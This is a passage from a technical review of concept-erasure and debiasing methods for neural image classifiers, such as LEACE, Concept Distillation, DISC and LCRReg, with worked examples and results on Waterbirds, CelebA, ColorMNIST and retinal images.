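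Ordinary training does far better here on CelebA and Waterbirds than in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues described earlier, probably in part because Klochkov and colleagues chose all the models using validation images with group labels. Compared with this stronger baseline, Deep Concept Removal did better on CelebA but much worse on Waterbirds. The researchers suggest that simple features such as backgrounds and colours are too deeply embedded in the network to remove cleanly. The result for coloured digits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points over five runs.

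The method is more clearly useful when a group is missing from the training data, because group-based methods then have no examples of it to reweight. A ResNet-18 trained with the method on CelebA images that included no blond men recognised 81.1% of blond men in the test set, compared with 73.3% after ordinary training. The standard deviations were 8.5 and 6.5 points, so even this gain is uncertain. Training is slow, and the method does not yet scale well to larger models.

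### What linear erasure guarantees

A concept can remain in the activations after a projection, and a linear classifier may still be able to find it. Activations have *linear guardedness* if no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual classification losses. *LEACE* (2023) shows that this is true if and only if images with and without the concept have the same mean activations.

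One half of the proof relies on the loss being convex. A linear classifier's average loss is then at least as high as it would be if every image's activations equaled the mean of its group. If the two group means are equal, the classifier would receive the same input for every image and could do no better than guess.

Under this condition, a transformation Pa + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when P maps the covariance between the activations and the confounder labels to zero. For a yes/no concept, that covariance points along the pattern direction, so projecting out the pattern direction works, but projecting out a classifier direction usually does not. In the photographs of cows, the classifier direction was (−1, 1). After it is removed, the mean activations with and without grass still differ by (0.5, 0.5).

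LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the transformation that achieves guardedness while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes/no concept with pattern direction c, we can write it as

a′ = a − c (u · (a − ā)) / (u · c), with u = Σ⁻¹c

where ā is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, assuming Σ has an inverse. The vector u is a classifier direction. LEACE uses it to estimate how much of the concept an image contains, because it cancels noise, and then subtracts that amount along the pattern direction. The four photographs of cows show the difference from P-ClArC:

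| Photograph | Activations | After P-ClArC | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, sharp | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) |
| Grass, blurred | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |
| No grass, sharp | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) |
| No grass, blurred | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |

Both methods make photographs with and without grass identical, but LEACE keeps the information about sharpness in the second activation. For a head with weights (2, 3), LEACE has the same effect as changing the weights to (5, 0), the same weights that training with a very strong penalty produced. LEACE and this training agree for any linear head that was the best fit by squared error, so LEACE in effect adjusts the other weights without any training.

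The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an activation a is equally often −1 and 1 in photographs with grass, and 0 in photographs without it. Its mean is 0 in both groups, but a nonlinear head that computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) detects grass perfectly. For language models, *LEACE* proposes erasing the concept again at every layer.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still rank images by the concept when images with and without it have the same mean score. If four photographs with grass score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and all those without grass score 0, both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen photograph with grass outranks one without it three times out of four.

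### Erasing the task along with the concept

For a spurious concept, equal means can be the wrong goal. Take the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, with a₁ = 1 for a cow and a₂ = 1 for grass. If a developer applies LEACE to all of them at once, the second activation becomes constant and the first becomes a₁ − 0.96(a₂ − 0.5):

| Group | Photographs | First activation after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
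| Cows on grass | 490 | 0.52 |
| Camels on sand | 490 | 0.48 |
| Cows on sand | 10 | 1.48 |
| Camels on grass | 10 | −0.48 |

The average is now 0.5 both with and without grass, as guardedness requires. But typical cows and typical camels are now almost indistinguishable, because grass predicted the animal so well that removing the information about grass removed nearly all the information about the animal. If the network later sees all four groups equally often, the averages differ again, at 0.02 with grass and 0.98 without, so grass has become evidence against a cow.

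Comparing photographs within each class, as for the pattern direction, avoids this because the projection then does not change a₁. A linear classifier can still predict "grass" for photographs of cows, but only because cows usually stand on grass. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes global guardedness from a constraint within each class of the task.

Methods that search for the concept with a classifier can remove useful information even when the concept and the task are unrelated. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) summarises, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out its weights and repeats this until prediction fails. For the four photographs of cows, the first round removes (−1, 1) and leaves some information about grass, as calculated above. The second round removes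 (1, 1), the only remaining direction, which leaves no information about grass, sharpness or anything else.

Training the classifier better does not necessarily solve this. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a setup designed to make a classifier learn only the concept's features, but the classifier still gave some weight to other features.

One response is to estimate the directions for the task and the spurious concept together, so the method does not mistake one for the other. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) compared this approach with ordinary training as the spurious correlation became stronger. When the correlation setting rose from 0.5 to 0.9, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.8% to 68.4% with ordinary training, but only from 81.5% to 80.3% with joint estimation.

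*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* argues that earlier attempts to preserve task information gave up linear guardedness, and seeks a way to keep both. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, achieves guardedness while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. This is possible only if the training data contain exceptions to the spurious correlation. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the task and confounder labels would be identical, and no method could erase the activations' covariance with one while preserving their covariance with the other.

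## Concept Distillation from a teacher network

The CAV-based corrections described so far compute the concept's direction inside the network they are meant to correct. A biased network may represent the concept badly, though. If every red image in its training data showed a zero, its activations may not separate "red" from "zero". In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta and colleagues instead compute the direction in a larger pre-trained network, the *teacher*, and use it to correct the biased network, the *student*. (Counterfactual distillation, one of five methods compared later, also uses a teacher.)

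They demonstrated the problem on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour and every zero is red. They computed a CAV for red by separating red patches from patches of other colours, then measured the cosine between this CAV and the activations for different kinds of image:

| Network | Red patches | Red zeros | Other red digits | Zeros in other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
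| Teacher | 0.084 | −0.013 | −0.009 | 0.005 |
| Teacher, converted to the student's activations | 0.287 | −0.044 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Student | −0.023 | −0.019 | −0.013 | 0.000 |

Although red patches defined the CAV, they have the lowest of the four scores in the student and the highest in the teacher. Gupta and colleagues conclude that only the teacher has learned the concept correctly. But the teacher's CAV hardly responds to red digits, which score slightly below zeros in other colours. It may represent a plain red patch rather than redness in general, whereas the correction has to work on digits.

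### From concept images to a corrected student

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the student and collect images with and without the concept. For colour, these were flat coloured patches and random white shapes on black.
2. Run both sets of images through the teacher and the student.
3. Train a small network to convert the teacher's activations into the student's.
4. Train a logistic regression to separate the two sets using the converted activations. Its weights are the CAV.
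5. Fine-tune the student on the task loss plus λ times a concept loss.

The teacher was DINO, a vision transformer that had learned from a large collection of images without labels. Its activations differ from the student's in number and meaning, so a direction in one network has no direct equivalent in the other. The converter is an autoencoder with an encoder E and a decoder D, each a single layer. For teacher activations f_T and student activations f_S, it minimises

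‖D(E(f_T)) − f_T‖² + ‖E(f_T) − f_S‖²

The first term preserves the teacher's information, and the second makes the converted activations resemble the student's.

These aims conflict, because if the converter reproduced the student's activations perfectly, the CAV would be the same as one computed in the student, and the teacher would add nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the error never reaches zero. On ColorMNIST it fell from 11 to 5. Larger converters reduced the error further but produced less accurate students. The method therefore depends on an imperfect conversion, which makes it hard to know what the CAV represents in the student. Gupta and colleagues could have tested this directly by inserting the concept into images and measuring the change in the student's activations, as Dreyer and colleagues did for their CAVs.

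Gupta and colleagues keep a CAV only if its classifier separates the two sets with more than 70% accuracy. They first used significance tests against many random sets, as Kim and colleagues did, but these took too long during training, and they report that the simpler filter worked equally well. However, the filter measures only how well a direction detects the concept. In a test on animal photographs, *SwordBench* (2026) found that the two types of classifier that separated the concepts perfectly did not necessarily give the largest accuracy gains when their directions were used for debiasing.

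### The concept loss

For an image x with activations a(x), the basic concept loss is

L_C(x) = |cos(∇L_o(a(x)), v)| = |∇L_o(a(x)) · v| / (‖∇L_o(a(x))‖ ‖v‖)

where L_o is the task loss and the gradient is taken with respect to the activations. The concept loss is 0 when the gradient is perpendicular to the CAV and 1 when it is parallel. The absolute value, like the square in RR-ClArC, makes both signs count alike. The total loss is L_o + λL_C, and values of λ near 20 worked best.

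Using the gradient of the task loss has an advantage over adding up the gradients of the class scores. For a photograph of a cow, in a network that chooses between cow and camel, the gradient is

∇L_o = −p_camel (∇h_cow − ∇h_camel)

where p_camel is the predicted probability of a camel. The concept loss therefore measures the effect of grass on the gap between the two scores, so opposite effects on the two classes do not cancel. The cosine also removes the factor p_camel, so the loss does not fade when the network is confident.

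To make the student more sensitive to a concept, the developer replaces L_C with 1 − L_C, which is smallest when the gradient is parallel to the CAV. Because L_C uses an absolute value, the new loss rewards the student equally for treating stripes as evidence for or against a zebra, so the task loss has to determine which it learns.

### Class prototypes

Gupta and colleagues wanted a loss for the chosen layer itself, but training data contain no correct answers for an intermediate layer. They use class prototypes as a substitute. They group the activations of each class into K clusters and take the cluster centres P₁, …, P_K as its prototype. In the experiments K was 7, and Gupta (2023), in *Leveraging Human-Centered Explanations for Model Improvement and Evaluation*, a master's thesis on the same work, describes using 200 images per class. The prototype loss is

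L_p(x) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖a(x) − Pₖ‖²

where the centres are those of the image's own class. The concept loss then uses the gradient of L_p instead of the gradient of L_o.

The formula can be simplified. The gradient of L_p is 2(a(x) − P̄), where P̄ is the mean of the cluster centres, so

L_C(x) = |cos(a(x) − P̄, v)|

Suppose the first activation represents a cow's shape, the second represents grass, and P̄ is (2, 1). A photograph at (2, 3) differs from P̄ only in grass, so its concept loss is 1, while a photograph at (4, 1) differs only in shape, so its loss is 0.

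The head does not appear in this formula. The loss penalises differences along the CAV between images of the same class, whether or not the output depends on the concept, so it is not a penalty on conceptual sensitivity as defined earlier. If every cow in the training data stands on the same amount of grass, the centre includes that grass and no image differs from it along the CAV, so the loss is zero even if the head relies entirely on grass.

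The loss helped in the ColorMNIST experiments, although one might expect it to have little effect when every zero in the training set is red. Perhaps the activations still varied along the colour direction because thick digits have more coloured pixels than thin ones.

#### Updating the prototypes and the CAV

Unlike RR-ClArC, which freezes the layers that produce the activations, Concept Distillation changes them, so the prototypes and the CAV can become outdated. Every few iterations, the developer recomputes the cluster centres and moves each stored centre 30% of the way towards its new value.

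Gupta and colleagues also tried recomputing the CAV after every 50, 100 or 200 iterations. In one run, the plotted concept loss fell from 105.98 to 9.51 over 200 iterations, then jumped to 20.61 when they updated the CAV, so the old CAV had made the correction look more complete than it was. (The plotted values are presumably sums or multiples, since a cosine cannot exceed 1.) But accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points between fixed and updated CAVs, so they kept the initial CAV in the main experiments.

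### Results on digits and faces

Three experiments used handwritten digits with a spurious concept that indicated the digit in every training image:

- **ColorMNIST** gives each digit a colour and inverts the colours in the test set.
- **DecoyMNIST** adds a grey patch at the edge of the image.
- **TextureMNIST**, which Gupta and colleagues created, fills each digit with a texture and uses random textures in the test set.

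The next table compares Concept Distillation with Ross and colleagues' pixel penalty and with two related methods, CDEP and EG, which penalise other measures of each pixel's importance.

| Method | ColorMNIST | DecoyMNIST | TextureMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.1% | 52.8% | 11.2% |
| Pixel penalty | 0.1% | 99.0% | 11.4% |
| CDEP | 31.0% | 97.2% | 10.2% |
| EG | 10.0% | 97.8% | 10.4% |
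| Concept loss without a teacher | 27.0% | 87.5% | 38.7% |
| Concept Distillation | 41.8% | 98.6% | 48.8% |
| Concept Distillation and pixel penalty | 50.9% | 99.0% | 56.6% |

Concept Distillation did best where the spurious concept was part of the digit. The older methods did about as well on grey patches, which have a fixed position. The often-quoted 50.9% accuracy on ColorMNIST comes from combining the concept loss with the pixel penalty. The concept loss alone reached 41.8%.

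The comparison on TextureMNIST is weaker than it looks. The uncorrected network scored exactly 11.35% on each of four test sets. This is the share of ones in the standard MNIST test set, so the network may have labelled every image "1". CDEP scored 10.18% on all four. Apparently neither network learned anything that carried over to the test digits, so a rival method could easily beat them.

Further tests suggest that the correction was incomplete. A network that ignored colour would be equally accurate on inverted and random colours. The network trained on ColorMNIST with both penalties scored 50.9% on inverted colours, 46.6% on random colours and 38.9% when every pixel had its own random colour. CDEP scored 23.4%, 37.4% and 33.1%. (Its result for inverted colours is 31.0% in the main comparison, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain.)

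The network trained on TextureMNIST reached 65.0% on random colours, higher than the network corrected for colour did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because textures contain colour information. A simpler explanation is that the network trained on digits with textures in place of colours, so it never learned to use colour as a shortcut.

The experiment with real photographs used BFFHQ, a set of faces in which most women are young and most men are old. The task was to classify gender, and the test set contained old women and young men. Accuracy was 56.9% without correction and 63.0% with Concept Distillation. Two other debiasing methods, EnD and DFA, reached 56.9% and 61.3%. The 1.7-point lead over DFA is smaller than the variation between DFA's runs, which was about 3.3 points, and 63% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

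Changing the concept images for age made almost no difference on BFFHQ. Comparing old people with young people, with people of all ages or with random internet images gave 62.8% or 63%. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign of stability. The results would also be similar if much of the improvement came from fine-tuning with any additional penalty. An experiment with an irrelevant concept would have distinguished the two explanations.

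The TCAV scores are also difficult to interpret. Gupta and colleagues count the drops in the scores for colour (0.52 to 0.21) and age (0.78 to 0.13) as reduced bias. If 0.5 is the ideal, as Dreyer and colleagues argue, both scores moved further from it, while the scores for textures (0.68 to 0.43) and grey patches (0.57 to 0.45) moved closer. Accuracy is the better evidence here, because the uncorrected ColorMNIST network had a score of 0.52, close to that ideal, despite getting almost every test image wrong.

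### What the teacher and the prototypes contribute

On ColorMNIST, both of the method's main components improved accuracy:

| Source of the CAV | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 10.0% | 27.0% |
| Teacher | 30.9% | 41.8% |

With neither, the student did no better than guessing among ten digits. Keeping the prototypes fixed reduced accuracy only slightly, from 41.8% to 40.0%. Using the gradient of the raw scores, as RR-ClArC does, gave 25.6%, but this test used a cosine penalty and a classifier direction.

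Gupta and colleagues report results only for the student's last convolutional layer. The method could use several layers at once, but they did not compare different choices of layer.

The size of the teacher made a large difference. A student with a DINO teacher of 85 million parameters reached 50.9% on ColorMNIST, while a teacher with 21 million led to 39%. To test a teacher that shares the student's bias, they replaced DINO with a network of the student's own design and trained it on digits with varying shares of biased colours:

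| Biased images in the teacher's training data | 5% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 40.5% | 33.2% | 30.4% | 28.7% | 23.2% | 23.6% |

Without a teacher, accuracy was 27.0%, so a heavily biased teacher was worse than none. A lightly biased one was almost as useful as DINO, despite being far smaller. A teacher trained on ordinary grey digits was unbiased but led to an accuracy of only 23.6%, presumably because it had never learned to represent colour. A developer therefore needs a teacher that has seen the concept in many contexts, which may be hard to find for an unusual medical artefact.

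#### How many concept images are necessary?

Gupta found that 100 to 150 concept images worked best for the digits and used about 50 for the faces. Much smaller sets may be unreliable. In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) computed ordinary CAVs from ten images with a concept and ten without. In most of the nine networks tested, these CAVs detected their concepts with about 65–73% accuracy, averaged over 468 concepts, so many would probably fail the 70% filter.

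*LG-CAV* also relies on a pre-trained model, but it describes the concept in words. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 1,000 images matches the description, then trains a CAV in the target network to reproduce those scores after adjusting for the difference in distribution. Together with the 20 labelled images, this raised the average accuracy for ResNet-18 from 68.9% to 77.5%. The method avoids converting one network's activations into another's, but it depends on CLIP matching images to the description accurately.

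#### Missing comparisons

Gupta and colleagues did not test pattern directions, and they did not report worst-group accuracy on datasets such as Waterbirds. Because no code was available for ClArC, they copied its published results, which were on a less biased version of ColorMNIST. They also did not train a classifier directly on the teacher's activations. If such a classifier recognised the digits despite their colours, a developer might not need to correct the student, unless the teacher was too large to use in practice.

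### Adding knowledge about light and materials

The same loss can build a known rule into a network. Gupta and colleagues applied it to intrinsic image decomposition, which splits a photograph into reflectance (the colour of the materials) and shading (the effect of the light). Changing the light should not affect the reflectance, and changing the materials should not affect the shading. They penalised both kinds of sensitivity in an existing network, using rendered scenes in which only the light or only the materials changed.

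The mean squared error for reflectance fell from 0.066 to 0.059, or to 0.052 when they trained only the reflectance part. Additional training without the concept loss raised the reflectance error to 0.080. The error for shading hardly changed. Their own measure of how well the network separates reflectance from shading improved much more, from 1.79 to 6.04 on synthetic scenes, but it is based on the kind of sensitivity that the training penalised.

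### Later tests on ImageNet and hate speech

Huang and colleagues compared Concept Distillation with their own method on ImageNet, using nine networks. Concept Distillation lowered accuracy in all nine, by 0.09 to 0.39 percentage points, while their method raised it by 0.22 to 0.68. This suggests that Concept Distillation is of little use for improving a network in general. It does not show how well Concept Distillation removes a known bias, because they were trying to align each class with a related concept and measured ordinary test accuracy.

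In *KTCR*, Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024) adapted the teacher, prototypes and concept loss to text to make a hate speech classifier more sensitive to implicit hate, such as hashtags that blame a nationality for a virus. The student was a RoBERTa language model trained on Wikipedia comments, and the teacher was a larger RoBERTa trained on implicitly hateful posts. They tested the student on posts about East Asia using the F1 score, which falls with both missed and false detections, and the AUC, which is the probability that a hateful post ranks above a harmless one.

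| Training | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Concept loss, no new examples for the student | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 3,000 new examples, no concept loss | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 3,000 new examples and concept loss, teacher trained on 3,000 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 new examples and concept loss, teacher trained on 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The concept loss alone raised F1 far more than AUC, which suggests that the student labelled more posts as hateful without becoming much better at distinguishing them from other posts. When the teacher and student each had 3,000 examples, the concept loss added 0.03 to the AUC and nothing to F1. The larger gains came with a teacher trained on more examples, but F1 on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 0.82 to 0.76.

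Garg and colleagues describe the loss inconsistently. They write that minimising 1 − L_C makes the student more sensitive to implicit hate, but their algorithm adds L_C, which would make the student less sensitive. Anyone reusing the method would have to check the sign of L_C.

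## Concepts taken from web images, image generators and synthetic data

Concept Distillation defined colour with plain patches instead of labelled digits. Other methods also take the concept from outside the training data, so nobody has to label the training images for the confounder. In the cow photographs, almost every picture of grass also shows a cow. A developer can instead collect pictures of empty fields, and a direction computed from them should not include the shape of a cow. However, the network may represent an empty field differently from the grass behind a cow.

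### Penalising a concept defined by outside pictures

CReg, the concept regularisation that Yang and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2023, is an early example. Its sensitivity penalty needs only a small set of chosen pictures, which can be unrelated to the task. For a bird classifier, the pictures could show lakes without birds. Yang and colleagues report that CReg outperformed ordinary training on several datasets, but this is a weak comparison because CReg uses information about the bias that ordinary training lacks.

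The same researchers later measured how closely the outside pictures have to resemble the training data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, used such pictures to guess the confounder labels instead of penalising sensitivity. For Waterbirds, their method, Concept DRO, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the birds.
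2. Generate 50 pictures of land and 50 of water, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations.
3. Compute the cosine between the resulting CAV and the activations of every training and validation image.
4. Split these scores into two clusters and label one "land" and the other "water".
5. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the guessed labels.

With 100 generated pictures, worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which used true labels for the whole dataset, did only slightly better, at 89.9% and 88.9%.

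These results depended on well-chosen prompts for the image generator. Yang and colleagues compared prompts that a developer might write with more or less knowledge of the data:

| Concept pictures | Prompts for Waterbirds | Worst group, Waterbirds | Prompts for CelebA | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training data | – | 89.3% | – | 87.2% |
| Near | Bamboo trees, broadleaf trees; ocean, lake | 88.5% | Female or male celebrity face | 87.9% |
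| Somewhat near | Landbird habitat; waterbird habitat | 80.1% | Female or male celebrity | 87.2% |
| Distant | Land background; water background | 53.1% | Female or male person | 75.6% |

With the vaguest prompts, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was lower than after ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers need not choose the pictures very carefully. The CelebA results support this better than the Waterbirds results, where changing the prompt from "bamboo trees" to "landbird habitat" lowered accuracy by eight points. The best prompts in effect describe how the dataset was built, and a developer would have to look at the backgrounds to know that they include bamboo. The number of pictures mattered less. Even with two pictures for each side, Concept DRO outperformed an earlier method that finds the groups by clustering.

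A sensitivity penalty is probably more demanding than Concept DRO, because its direction has to do more than separate land from water, as explained earlier.

Image generators have their own biases. If the generated female celebrities are blond more often than the male ones, the CAV for "female" will include blond hair, which a CelebA classifier has to recognise. Concept DRO would then label some blond men as women, while a penalty would weaken the network's response to blond hair. Using the same generator for both sets keeps their shared style out of the CAV, but not differences such as hair colour. The 88.0% on CelebA suggests that the problem was not serious there.

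### A bank of generated concepts

Both methods require the developer to name the spurious concept. DISC, the method in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), instead searches a bank of 224 candidate concepts, each with 200 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It computes a classifier direction for each concept by comparing that concept's pictures with pictures of the others.

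The search assumes that a spurious concept is useful in some parts of the data and not in others, whereas a valid one is useful everywhere. A bed may help to identify cats in indoor photographs but not in outdoor ones. DISC looks for such differences in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network and use its activations and predictions to divide the images of each class into clusters.
2. Combine one cluster from each class, chosen at random, into an "environment", and repeat until every cluster belongs to one.
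3. For each environment, compute how strongly a training step would move each class's final weights along each CAV.
4. For the class most associated with a concept, compute the variance of these values across environments.

Suppose the values for "bed" and the class "cat" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three environments, while those for "pointed ears" are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The variance is 0.127 for the bed and only 0.007 for the ears, so DISC treats the bed as far more suspicious. Wu and colleagues call this variance "concept sensitivity", but unlike conceptual sensitivity as defined earlier, it measures how much what is learned from the data varies between environments, not how the output responds to the concept.

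DISC then blends pictures of the suspicious concept into images of the other classes:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)c

Here x might be a photograph of a dog, c a picture of a bed and λ a random number between 0 and 1. The label stays "dog". Concepts with a higher variance appear more often, and DISC recomputes the variances in every epoch. Like A-ClArC, it spreads the concept across classes, but it changes the images instead of the activations.

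The table compares DISC with ordinary training and with the best of the other methods that Wu and colleagues tested. The first three rows give worst group accuracy, and the last gives the AUC:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| FMoW, satellite images | 32.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
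| ISIC, skin lesions | 36.4% | 45.5% | 55.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise DISC's gains of 7.5 points on MetaShift and 9.6 on skin lesions. The MetaShift gain is solid, but the skin-lesion gain is less impressive because DISC still did only slightly better than random guessing, which would give an AUC of 50%. The training images of lesions exaggerated seven spurious correlations, and the ordinary network did worse than guessing, ranking harmless lesions above melanomas more often than not. On the satellite images, DISC's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the minority groups, which requires the labels that DISC is supposed to avoid.

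The bank does not have to contain the exact concept. It had no entry for "ruler", but in the skin images DISC flagged "stripes", which resemble a ruler's markings. When Wu and colleagues removed "bed" and "sofa" from the bank, DISC flagged "fireplace" and "bedrooms" for cats instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Removing "bamboo" and "forest" lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points on Waterbirds.

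A more serious weakness is that variation does not prove a concept is spurious. Whiskers are visible in close-ups of cats but not in distant shots, so their usefulness also varies. If the bank included whiskers, DISC might blend them into photographs of dogs. Wu and colleagues restrict the bank to suitable categories for each dataset, which helps but requires some human judgement. They also acknowledge that if every cat in the training data lay on a bed, no method of this kind could identify whether the cat or the bed was the valid concept.

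### Mining concepts from the training images

Later methods don't use a concept bank. Arefin et al. (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, discover concepts that recur across the training images and balance them during training. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, find concepts with a diffusion model, an image generator that produces pictures by gradually removing noise.

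The diffusion model learns to rebuild each image from a small set of codes, which encourages each code to represent a separate feature, such as colour. Zhao and colleagues train a linear classifier on the codes and average each code over the images classified with the highest confidence. They treat the codes that most influence the classifier in both classes as spurious and derive confounder labels from them.

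Zhao and colleagues train two small sets of inputs to a frozen image network, one to learn the task and the other to learn the spurious concept. They project each set of features away from the other, so that removing the spurious concept, such as the background, is less likely to remove what the task needs, such as the bird. They train at most 0.22% of the model's parameters and report the highest worst-group accuracy on four datasets among methods that use no group labels.

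The selection assumes that the features a biased classifier relies on most are the spurious ones. If the bird's shape were the easiest cue, the method could label the shape as spurious. A person can read the name of a concept that DISC flags and reject it, but has to work out what a diffusion code represents before judging it.

### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

All these methods can miss a spurious concept, and correcting only some of them can make the network rely more on the rest. Suppose a linear head separates cows from camels using the animal's shape, the grass and a fence around the pasture. Each cue averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels in the training data, with independent noise of variance 1 for shape, ¼ for grass and ½ for the fence. If the classes are equally large and the cow label is 1 and the camel label −1, the weights that minimise the squared error are:

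| Cues the head may use | Weight on shape | Weight on grass | Weight on fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shape and fence | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shape only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the head for grass doubles its weight on the fence. A typical cow on grass without a fence has cues of 1, 1 and −1. The original head scores it 0.125 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.375 and correctly labels it a cow. After the grass correction, the score is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the head labels it a camel. A developer who tested the corrected head only on cows with a fence but no grass would miss this failure.

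Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in DISC when they tested a version that computed the variances only once, from an ordinarily trained network. On the satellite and skin images, this version removed the correlations of the most suspicious concepts but could worsen those of other concepts. It also did worse on both datasets than blending in concepts at random. Recomputing the variances in every epoch lets DISC respond when the network switches to another shortcut, if the concept bank contains something that resembles that shortcut.

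### Rewarding clinical signs

Instead of listing every shortcut, a developer can name the concepts that the network should use. Concept Distillation can be used this way by reversing its loss, as Gupta and colleagues describe. Corbetta and colleagues designed LCRReg for this purpose.

The first step is to compute CAVs for the wanted concepts from the synthetic pictures described earlier. Corbetta and colleagues made 128 pairs of these pictures for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. When the patches pasted into each picture came from only one source image, a linear classifier could hardly separate the two sets, but with five or ten source images it did much better. The sets were about equally separable in a network trained on other retinal photographs, which suggests that the difference between datasets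 was not a major obstacle.

LCRReg then adds a term to the training loss that pulls the activations a towards the CAVs:

L = 1 − cos(a, â)

where â is the projection of a onto the space spanned by the CAVs. If the only CAV is (1, 0) and the activations are (3, 4), then â is (3, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. The loss falls as the second activation shrinks, whatever that activation represents. LCRReg therefore discourages unnamed shortcuts along with everything else outside the chosen concepts.

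However, the loss does not guarantee that the network will use the chosen concept. Suppose a coloured marker reveals the diagnosis in the training images. If the network changes its earlier layers to produce activations of (1, 0) for images with the marker and (−1, 0) for images without it, the loss is zero, but the CAV now represents the marker. Corbetta and colleagues recognise that a network may satisfy both losses with a shortcut. They tried to prevent this by training on the task, then on the concept loss alone, then on the task again with the earlier layers frozen. On synthetic images of shapes, this did significantly worse than using both losses together.

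Those synthetic images tested whether a network could detect squares when every square in the training data had diagonal stripes and no square in the test data did. LCRReg significantly improved accuracy. Computing the CAVs once at the start worked best, because frequent updates made training unstable.

In a harder test, Corbetta and colleagues added markers to the retinal photographs that matched the diagnosis in training, then swapped them between the classes for testing. The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, before and after adding LCRReg:

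| Network | Markers swapped | No markers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8% → 31.5% | 75.3% → 80.1% |
| ResNet152 | 14.6% → 16.8% | 84.8% → 82.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.7% → 65.7% | 88.9% → 85.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0% → 49.1% | 79.7% → 66.3% |

Only DenseNet121 ended up better than guessing when the markers were swapped. ResNet152, the largest network, hardly improved, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant. InceptionV3 improved a lot but lost 13 points on images without markers.

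LCRReg produced small gains on photographs from other sources. Average balanced accuracy on five unseen datasets rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, while accuracy on the original dataset fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. A rival method that predicts the diagnosis partly through named concepts reached 59.8% on the unseen datasets without LCRReg and 61.2% with it.

The strength of the loss was also hard to choose. When Corbetta and colleagues tuned it on validation images that contained the same markers as the training images, LCRReg gave almost no protection. They got better results by reusing the settings from the synthetic shapes. A developer without such a controlled test would not know which settings to trust.

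### Rewarding the parts of an object

LCRReg requires an expert to mark the clinical signs in some images. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) automates this step for everyday objects. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts then creates a mask of these parts for each image. Elisha and colleagues kept only the concepts that the segmentation model found in more than 15% of a class's sample images, which left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes.

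They then fine-tuned vision transformers using a heatmap that gives each patch of the image a relevance Φ between 0 and 1. The loss contains the average of −log Φ inside the mask and the average of −log(1 − Φ) outside it. A background patch adds 2.3 to the sum in the second average if its relevance is 0.9, but only 0.1 if its relevance is 0.1. Another term keeps the network's predictions close to the original ones, because accuracy falls sharply without it.

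Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each class. The table shows accuracy for one of the transformers, ViT-B, on ordinary ImageNet images, on photographs chosen because standard models misclassify them (ImageNet-A), and on objects in unusual positions and surroundings (ObjectNet):

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
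| Masks of the whole object | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| Masks of the concepts | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |

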